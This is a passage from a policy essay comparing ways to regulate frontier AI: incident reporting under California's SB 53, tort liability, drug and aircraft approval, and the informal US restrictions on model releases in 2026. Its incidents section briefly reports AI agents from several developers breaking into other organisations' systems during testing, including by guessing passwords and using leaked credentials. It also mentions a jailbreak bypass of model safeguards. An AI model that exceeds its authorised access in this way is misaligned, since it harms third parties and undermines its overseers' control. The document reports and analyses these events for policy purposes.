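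The public knows even less about incidents. The state office that receives companies' reports doesn't have to publish a summary until 2027, and that summary will combine the reports and leave out names, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). There is no public count of reports for the first year. A timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* shows that most of what people learned about AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems in 2026 came from other sources.

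| Whose models | What they broke into | How the public found out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack in July, and OpenAI then connected it to its own agents |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced the result on 30 July |
| Meta | One company | Meta disclosed it in early August and blamed an error in a contractor's test |
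| Google | Three companies | Google disclosed it on 18 September, four months later, after a *Wall Street Journal* inquiry |

SB 53 defines an incident narrowly, so it may not have required developers to report all of these cases. In Google's tests, a model guessed passwords in one case and found login details in a public repository in two others. Nobody was hurt, so Google could perhaps have told California nothing without breaking the law. In their Carnegie report on the law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California needs to ensure that companies report enough information about serious incidents. In a joint statement on 3 September, published by the New York State Assembly, the sponsors of the state frontier laws called the recent behaviour of AI agents a "warning shot", but they could draw only on what was already public.

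No fine under SB 53 seems to have become public. This might mean that companies are complying, or that the attorney general can't yet tell when they aren't. A bigger test of the law will come when a company clearly departs from its published framework, because the framework is the promise the state can enforce.

### When lawsuits work

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal scholar and economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits with safety rules as ways of making people take care. If a company expects to pay for all the harm it causes, it has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Shavell identified three conditions in which this works badly:

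- The harm could exceed everything the company owns.
- The company might escape a lawsuit, because victims can't identify the cause, the harm appears years later, or each victim loses too little to sue.
- The regulator knows more than the company about the risk and how to reduce it.

Shavell also saw an advantage in lawsuits, because courts incur costs only when someone is harmed, while a regulator has to supervise careful companies too. He concluded that a sensible society would often use both lawsuits and regulation.

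The Character.AI case avoided most of these problems. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024, eight months after her son's death, and could name the chatbot he had used because his conversations survived. The defendants could afford to pay because they included Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. Character.AI also knew far more than any regulator about how teenagers used its product. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed, and late that year, shortly before the settlement, the company barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

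The change came after Garcia's son had died. The lawsuit probably contributed to it, but other families had sued by then, and federal regulators and senators were also pressing the company. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the company was liable, and other developers learned less than they would have from a judgment. Private settlements only partly support Kaminski's argument that lawsuits both compensate people and bring new information into the law. More rulings may come, because families have filed a growing number of wrongful-death claims against OpenAI, Google and other AI companies.

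A catastrophe would meet the first two of Shavell's conditions. The harm could exceed the assets of even a very rich developer, leaving it with too little reason to take care. The developer might also escape a lawsuit. If terrorists released a virus, investigators might never learn which model had helped them, or whether the terrorists had needed its help. A court might decide that the terrorists' crime, rather than the developer's carelessness, was the legal cause of the harm.

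Shavell's condition about knowledge, by contrast, favors liability over regulation, since developers usually understand their models better than officials do. Their knowledge is a good reason to let them design many of their own safeguards, but it doesn't give them a reason to care about harm beyond what they could pay for.

### Weil's punitive damages

Nobody can collect damages after the worst disasters, so Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts charge developers for the risk earlier. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that reveals a danger of catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that could have happened. Weil also wants compulsory insurance, and strict liability for some AI harms so that victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness.

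Suppose a developer releases an agent that has a one in 50,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $200 million. If experts expect the same fault to cause about four smaller accidents, each successful victim should receive $50 million in punitive damages on top of compensation. The developer would then face the full expected cost of the risk while it still had the money to pay. Weil would make the awards largest where the precautions that prevent the small accident also help prevent the disaster.

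American law would obstruct Weil's proposal. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, so judges or legislators would have to drop that requirement. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court also said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If each of the four accidents did $2 million of damage, an award of $50 million would be 25 times the compensation. At nine times the compensation, the four awards would total $72 million, about a third of the expected loss.

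A jury would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and experts' estimates differ by a factor of ten or more. If the jury put the probability at one in 5,000, the award would be ten times as large, and some companies might abandon useful products.

The most basic limit of Weil's method is that it needs a small accident to happen before the catastrophe. It suits the Hugging Face incident fairly well, because the direct damage was minor and the behaviour suggested something much worse. But the first successful attack with an engineered virus might be the catastrophe, so the method is poorly suited to that risk. A developer that expects no warning accidents would expect no punitive damages, even if its model were very dangerous.

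### British banks before 2008

Britain's financial supervision before 2008 is a well-known example of light-touch regulation that failed. In 2005 Gordon Brown, then the finance minister, promised business leaders "not just a light touch but a limited touch". The Financial Services Authority (FSA) took a similar approach to banks. According to the *Turner Review*, which the FSA's own chairman published in 2009, the agency had assumed that markets generally correct themselves and that a bank's managers and board were better placed than officials to judge its risks. Supervisors therefore focused more on whether a bank had suitable systems and people than on whether its business was sound.

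In June 2007, for example, the FSA allowed Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that depended heavily on short-term borrowing, to use its own risk models to calculate how much capital it needed. In July the bank announced a higher dividend. By September it could no longer borrow enough, and customers queued to withdraw their savings. The government nationalised the bank in February 2008 and later put £45.5 billion into Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS). The FSA's 2011 report on RBS found that supervisors had been too willing to rely on assurances from senior managers and boards.

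Frontier AI regulation closely resembles bank regulation in one respect, since California also leaves developers to decide how to measure their own risks. The Illinois audit will mostly check whether developers followed the framework they wrote. Northern Rock had an approved method and met its capital requirement, but the requirement didn't account for the risk that lenders would stop lending to it.

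The comparison with British bank regulation is weaker as an argument for licensing. British banks already needed a licence, and the FSA had strong powers that it chose not to use. International capital rules were also too lenient, and banks failed in countries with other styles of supervision. A bank's creditors and shareholders have some reason to watch it because they lose money when it fails, but most of the people an AI catastrophe would hurt are neither creditors nor shareholders of the developer. Governments could also limit the damage from the banking crisis by spending money, which wouldn't help much against a virus.

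Before 2008, American supervisors kept examiners permanently inside the largest banks, much as Amodei now wants evaluators to work inside AI companies. Citigroup had such examiners and still needed a government rescue. Working inside a company gives officials a better chance of seeing a problem early, but they also need to challenge the company while it is making money and nothing has gone wrong.

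## What government approval of releases would cost

A law requiring official approval would take the decision to release a model away from the company, so releases would depend less on the company's good behaviour. Critics say the public would be worse off because useful models would arrive later, large developers would shape the rules to keep rivals out, politicians would misuse the power, and China would catch up. Drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors have needed approval for decades, and in June 2026 the US government began deciding informally which AI models could go on general sale, so these claims can be judged against experience.

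### How long approval takes

People who want a licence for AI most often point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines the agency's method, approval regulation, as compulsory testing combined with a veto. A company tests a new molecule on animals, then on a few healthy people to check for toxicity, and then on larger groups of patients to see whether it is safe and effective. It submits the results in an enormous dossier, and the agency decides whether the drug can go on sale. Because the company can't sell the drug without approval, the agency can dictate how the tests are run. After approval, the agency can still demand more trials, change the label or withdraw the drug.

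Testing a drug takes much longer than deciding whether to approve it. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen estimated in 2016 that an American drug took about eight years on average to get from its first human trial to approval, including 16 months for the FDA's review. A faster review could therefore save only a small part of that time.

| Product | Time | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New drug | About 8 years | Human trials and the FDA's review |
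| New type of aircraft | 5 to 9 years, according to the US aviation regulator | The whole certification process, much of it alongside design and flight tests |
| NuScale's small nuclear reactor | About 6 years | Application to certification of the design, in January 2023 |
| Frontier AI model, under the June 2026 executive order | Up to 30 days | Voluntary government access before release |

Reviews as long as the first three would be useless for frontier AI. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, so even a ten-month review of Fable 5 would have ended after its successor was ready. Similarly, by the time NuScale got its certificate, it was planning a more powerful version of the reactor, which needed another approval.

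Short product lives also make each delay less harmful. A patient with no existing treatment may die waiting for a drug, but someone waiting for a new AI model can usually keep using the last one. They go without the new model's improvements for as long as the review lasts. That loss could still be large if the new model can do something important that the old one can't, such as finding flaws in hospital software before criminals do.

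### What drug delays have cost and prevented

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and spend the money on reviewers. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001, according to Congress's audit office. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn as unsafe caused the loss of at most 56,000. They got the first figure by converting economic gains into years of life, so it isn't a count of patients saved, but the comparison suggests that the old delays did more harm than good.

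The best-known case on the other side is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received the American application in 1960. Approval was then automatic unless the agency objected within 60 days, and Kelsey kept rejecting the application as incomplete until evidence of harm emerged from Europe. The United States had 17 known cases, even though the company had already given doctors samples for what it called trials. If Kelsey had been less persistent, automatic approval would have let the drug onto the market.

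How strict a regulator should be depends on what patients lose from each kind of mistake, so neither example settles the question. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) compared the harm of approving a useless drug with the harm of rejecting a good one. A trial normally has to keep the chance of passing an ineffective drug to 2.5 percent. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, they thought 24 to 28 percent would be better. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, they preferred 1.2 to 1.5 percent, which is stricter than the usual standard.

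An AI regulator could vary its standard in the same way, checking a model slightly better than its predecessor quickly and taking much longer over one that might help someone make a virus. The shorter approval times after 1992 also show that some delay comes from too few staff, which a government can fix with money. The FDA has been much faster still in an emergency. Pfizer asked for emergency authorisation of its Covid-19 vaccine on 20 November 2020, after a trial with tens of thousands of participants, and got it on 11 December.

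Nuclear power shows how delay can cause harm outside the regulated industry. Kharecha and Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear plants had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971 by replacing fossil fuels. Strict licensing probably caused deaths where it led to coal plants instead of reactors, although construction costs and public opposition also limited reactor building. A regulator whose only job is to prevent reactor accidents has little reason to count deaths from coal. An AI regulator with a similarly narrow job might not count the harm when delaying a model's release also delays a medicine.

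### Why drug approval is hard to copy

Carpenter and Ezell identify the conditions that make drug approval workable and find that frontier AI lacks most of them. They take no position on whether the benefits of drug approval justify its burdens.

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A clear product to approve | A particular molecule | A model that anyone with its weights can retrain or connect to new tools |
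| Known dangers | Doctors know to look for liver and heart damage, and can measure how often it occurs | Some of the worst dangers have never happened, and nobody may have thought of others |
| Visible tests | Companies register trials, and hospitals and outside scientists take part | Companies run most tests privately |
| Visible development | Selling an unapproved drug widely is hard to hide | Large training runs need huge data centres, but smaller ones are easier to conceal |
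| Little danger before sale | An abandoned molecule usually sits on a shelf | Someone could steal an unreleased model, and the developer may be using it |

Approval is slower and less informative when it is unclear whether a modified model counts as a new product. If every retrained version counts as new, the regulator faces a constant queue. If small changes don't count, a developer could turn an approved model into a dangerous one through a series of small changes. Results about one version may also not apply to another, whereas the FDA can pool data from thousands of patients who took the same drug.

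Carpenter and Ezell were most worried about the lack of good indicators of catastrophic risk and about enforcement. They compared AI testing to the stress tests that financial supervisors ran before 2008, which didn't include a large enough fall in house prices. Monitoring after approval can be weak even in medicine. Companies had promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, but had completed only 26 of them five years later. If an AI regulator approved a model on condition that its developer kept testing it, the regulator would have to check that the tests took place.

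One feature of drug approval does suit AI. A drug company makes most of its money from new products, so it has a strong reason not to mislead an agency whose approval it will soon need again. Frontier developers release models every few months, so they would have even more reason to protect their reputation with a regulator.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of government approval. In 1906, American law let officials inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but not block them beforehand. As testing methods improved, the law added review before sale in the 1930s and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962. They think governments could similarly learn how to define and test AI models through lighter rules. Existing state laws could start that process. But Carpenter and Ezell warn that a catastrophe during the learning period might be impossible to recover from.

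### How often early warnings are wrong

An approval system would also stop some models that would have done no harm. The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013, mostly describes the opposite mistake, in which governments ignored signs of danger from products such as asbestos and leaded petrol. In the second volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner looked at alleged false alarms. They had searched the literature and interviewed experts on regulation, and found 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction. They accepted only four:

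- the American swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976;
- restrictions on the sweetener saccharin;
- restrictions on irradiated food;
- the response to a fungus that attacked American maize in 1970.

The result depends on what Hansen and Tickner counted. They counted a case only if a government had acted on a suspected danger that later turned out not to justify the action. They excluded real risks, alarms that never led to regulation, and cases where scientists still disagreed. They classified separately any case where a precaution created a different danger. Wiener, who warned that replacing asbestos brake linings might increase road deaths, would count that kind of harm as a central drawback of precaution.

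Leaving out disputed cases also makes false alarms look rarer than they are, because a ban can prevent people from collecting the evidence that would show it was unnecessary. If a regulator keeps an AI model off the market, nobody learns how the public would have used it. The 88 cases are also ones that critics chose to complain about, and nobody knows how many precautionary decisions governments made altogether, so four out of 88 isn't an error rate.

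A count of cases also doesn't show how serious each one was. In the swine flu campaign, officials vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and about one in 100,000 developed a paralysing nerve disorder as a result. By contrast, the American response to saccharin was mainly a warning label, which Congress removed in 2000. The review is good evidence that many famous examples of overreaction are weaker than they sound, but poor evidence of how often an AI regulator would stop a safe model, especially with tests as unreliable as today's.

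### Rules that suit the largest developers

Approval could also lead to regulatory capture, the danger that Kaminski saw in rules that officials revise as they learn. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was suspicious of companies seeking antitrust exemptions and also objected to the regulations they requested. He said they were "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, similarly complained about Silicon Valley companies writing the rules.

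The worry about approval costs is reasonable because they fall more heavily on small companies. In a hypothetical example, if preparing one application cost $20 million, it would take up 2 percent of a $1 billion annual research budget and 40 percent of a $50 million one.

The usual answer is a threshold that exempts smaller companies. California's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic's proposed framework would cover only companies that pass a high revenue or spending test. A company with a $50 million budget would pay nothing under either, so these rules could help it compete with Anthropic. These thresholds are fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of Ferguson's charge.

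They don't remove the danger altogether. A growing company would face the full cost when it crossed the line, and a later government could lower the line. Large developers could also influence the tests, for example by making their own safety methods the official standard. Carpenter and Ezell also suggest that approval may work best in an industry with few companies, because a regulator can watch them more easily. A regulator might then come to prefer such an industry even without being bribed or lobbied.

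In August, Ferguson had called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reported that he was more worried about monopolies in chips, energy and construction. If he is right about costs, a spending threshold would exempt a growing number of capable developers. That would help competition but weaken the protection approval is meant to provide. A government can reduce this problem by also covering any model that scores high enough on tests of dangerous abilities, but some small companies would then bear the cost of approval.

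### When the company checks itself

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how an approval system can fail even when every formal step is completed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do some certification work on its behalf because it lacks the staff to examine everything. Boeing applied for approval of the MAX in 2012 and received it in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

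In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, a system that automatically pushed the plane's nose down. According to a 2020 US House committee report, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to the system in a simulator in 2012 and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the agency itself didn't. Boeing later made the system more powerful. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about the change.

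The FAA also made a mistake after approval. It estimated after the first crash that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash happened about three months later.

An AI regulator would be under the same pressure to delegate, since most of the experts work for the developers. Anthropic's proposal requires evaluators with no financial interest in the developer they review, whereas the Boeing employees had a financial interest in Boeing. But an independent evaluator can also miss a problem if the developer doesn't mention an alarming test or changes the model after the review. The 737 MAX is therefore a good reason to give evaluators direct access to a developer's records and to require a new review after important changes.

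The Boeing case is a weaker argument against approval itself. Large American airlines flew from February 2009 to April 2018 without a fatal passenger accident, and certification was probably one reason. Without certification, Boeing would have had the same commercial reasons to hurry and less need to explain its design.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

President Trump signed the executive order on voluntary testing on 2 June 2026, and Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 a week later. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. It did so under export controls, laws that restrict the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

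Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic believed the bypass found by Amazon researchers was the reason, and argued that applying this standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. An unnamed White House official told *Politico* that the government had first spent hours pleading with the company to cooperate. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply.

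The evidence that emerged later mostly favours Anthropic's view of the risk, though much of it comes from the company. Every other model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, considered both the old and new safeguards extremely strong. Anthropic nevertheless trained a filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the episode still inconvenienced users after they got the model back.

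The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with officials on future models and report malicious activity. DW reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

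Some observers doubted that security was the only motive. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the administration over military uses of its models, and in March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which led to a lawsuit. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* described the outcome as the worst kind of licensing, imposed arbitrarily and after the fact. Nobody has shown that officials acted out of revenge, but people outside the government can't rule it out because officials didn't publish a standard or their evidence. That uncertainty is a drawback of using the power this way.

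### GPT-5.6 and licensing without a law

Two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had made such a request before a release. On 26 June OpenAI gave the model to about 20 companies that the government had approved. It had shown officials the model over the previous month and had expected to stagger the launch, but not to need approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* said this process shouldn't become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems.

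The public got the model on 9 July, after Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". The delay was 13 days, far shorter than a drug review. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the talks collaborative and said the company had made many changes during them, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). Some of those changes may have made the model safer, but outsiders can't tell whether the public benefited from the wait without a published account of what officials asked for.

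No statute required OpenAI to ask permission, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that the government has created a licensing system in practice. In *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October 2026), he points out that the framework is still secret, so the public doesn't know which models it covers, who has seen it, or whether companies can share models with foreign governments. Dean Ball, who has very different politics, predicted when Trump signed the order that it would become an involuntary licence in practice, as he recalled in Hyperdimensional.

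In the Center for American Progress paper *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner describes hypothetical ways a president could abuse the power to approve releases. Officials could secretly give one political party's committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other party's. They could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested, or demand changes to a model's answers about politics. Conner also accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model.

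### Limits on the power to stop a model

Most of the critics want Congress to define this power rather than abolish it. The Atlantic Council proposes public criteria for restricting a model, including how severe a problem must be and how a company can appeal. The Commerce Department could act only on a written finding from CAISI. For emergency orders, the government would have to document broad, continuing harm and send its finding to congressional committees within 48 hours. An order would lapse after 30 days unless officials produced new evidence. Conner would also let courts review a restriction and Congress vote to overturn it.

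The government could publish the level of hacking ability that triggers a review of an AI model while keeping its testing methods secret. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government has long done this with encryption, publishing in its export rules the strength that triggers a review while keeping its own methods classified.

| Proposed limit | What it might have changed in June 2026 |
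| --- | --- |
| Public criteria (Atlantic Council, De Mooy) | Anthropic could have checked Fable 5 against them before release |
| Written finding from CAISI (Atlantic Council) | Officials might have had no grounds for the order, since CAISI thought the safeguards strong |
| Notice to Congress within 48 hours (Atlantic Council) | Committees would have seen the evidence by 14 June |
| Expiry after 30 days (Atlantic Council) | Nothing, because the government lifted the controls sooner |
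| Court review (Center for American Progress) | A judge might have suspended the order, but only by acting within days |

The written finding looks like the most useful of these limits, because it would have applied before users lost access. But companies may tell CAISI less if what they say can lead to a ban, so the Atlantic Council wants review criteria that don't depend on information companies volunteer. A law requiring developers to hand over test results would deal with this problem better than a voluntary scheme.

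Free speech law may also limit government approval of releases. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it isn't clear that model weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but argues that any licence for them should include the protections that speech receives. Those protections usually include clear standards, quick decisions and prompt access to a court.

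Legal limits on regulators can't stop every informal threat. American broadcasters hold their licences under a detailed statute and can go to court to defend them. But in September 2025 the chairman of the communications regulator hinted that stations might have trouble with their licences if they kept showing the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, and ABC took his programme off the air for several days. The regulator had made no formal decision that a court could review. An AI company that needed approval every few months would be easy to pressure in the same way.

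However, the June events weaken the political argument against an approval law, because they happened without one. A government that can already withdraw a model under export controls doesn't need an approval law to abuse its power. To prevent such abuse, Congress would have to create a new agency with careful procedures and also restrict the use of export controls against AI models already on sale. Otherwise, officials who disliked the new procedures could go back to export controls.

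### Whether restraint hands the lead to China

The last objection is that American rules don't bind Chinese developers. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the June restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies develop and sell competing models. The danger to sales seems real, because a foreign hospital that lost access to Fable 5 overnight has a good reason to prefer a Chinese model it can download and keep, even if the American one is better. But this danger comes mainly from unpredictable restrictions that single out foreigners. A 30-day review with a published deadline would worry the hospital much less.

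The effect on research depends on what the government has to approve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese developers are six months behind American ones. If each American model waits 30 days before public release while its developer keeps working on the next one, customers get every model a month late, but the delays don't add up. If all research had to stop for 60 days in each of four generations, American developers would lose eight months, which is more than their lead. The 60-day wait that Amodei proposed falls between these cases, because researchers could keep using the previous model.

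In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) rejects the idea that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice." He argues that it depends on three false promises: that a technical lead will last, that deregulation speeds up innovation, and that winning the race makes a country safer. On the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months, so a country that drops its safeguards gains only a brief advantage. Those figures are from early 2025, however, and in late 2026 the best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones.

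Abiri's point about short leads is also an argument against approval. If Chinese developers will soon release something similar, an American licence can keep a dangerous ability out of criminals' hands for only a few months, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor prefer better defences. Both arguments can be right, because a few months are worth having if defenders use them to repair software, but much less valuable otherwise.

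Abiri's evidence on innovation comes largely from environmental law, where research has generally found that regulation does little damage to competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. A limit on exhaust fumes gives carmakers a target but doesn't make them wait for official approval before selling each new car. This evidence therefore supports clear safety standards better than it supports case-by-case approval.

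On security, Abiri argues that a race without rules would spread tools for disinformation soon and for biological weapons later, and might eventually produce systems that nobody can control. The argument is strongest for loss of control, because an American system that escaped its developer would endanger Americans regardless of which country had built such a system first. It doesn't rebut the view that American companies are more careful than their rivals and should therefore stay ahead. The example with a reckless rival also depended on whether the rival was less careful, and a short delay is much less likely than a long halt to let such a rival get ahead.

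Access to chips may affect competition with Chinese developers more than a short review would. *The Business Times* reported in November that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. A US rule that took effect that month requires licences for many of those chips. If such controls work as intended, they could give American regulators more time than a 30-day review would take. The newspaper attributed Moonshot's forecast to unnamed sources, though, and Chinese companies may find other suppliers.

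Other countries might also copy a strict system instead of exploiting it. Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe's drug rules were once looser than those of the United States but moved towards the American approach, and many observers now consider them stricter. But drug companies wanted access to the large American market, and weaker rules in other countries didn't make American patients less safe. A dangerous AI model released abroad could harm Americans within hours, so Carpenter and Ezell think international agreement matters more for AI than for medicine.

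The United States and China have so far agreed on very little. In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. China said in its account of the meeting that AI should remain under human control. Neither side promised to test a model before release or to hold one back. The benefits of an American approval law would therefore have to outweigh its drawbacks even if China adopted nothing similar.
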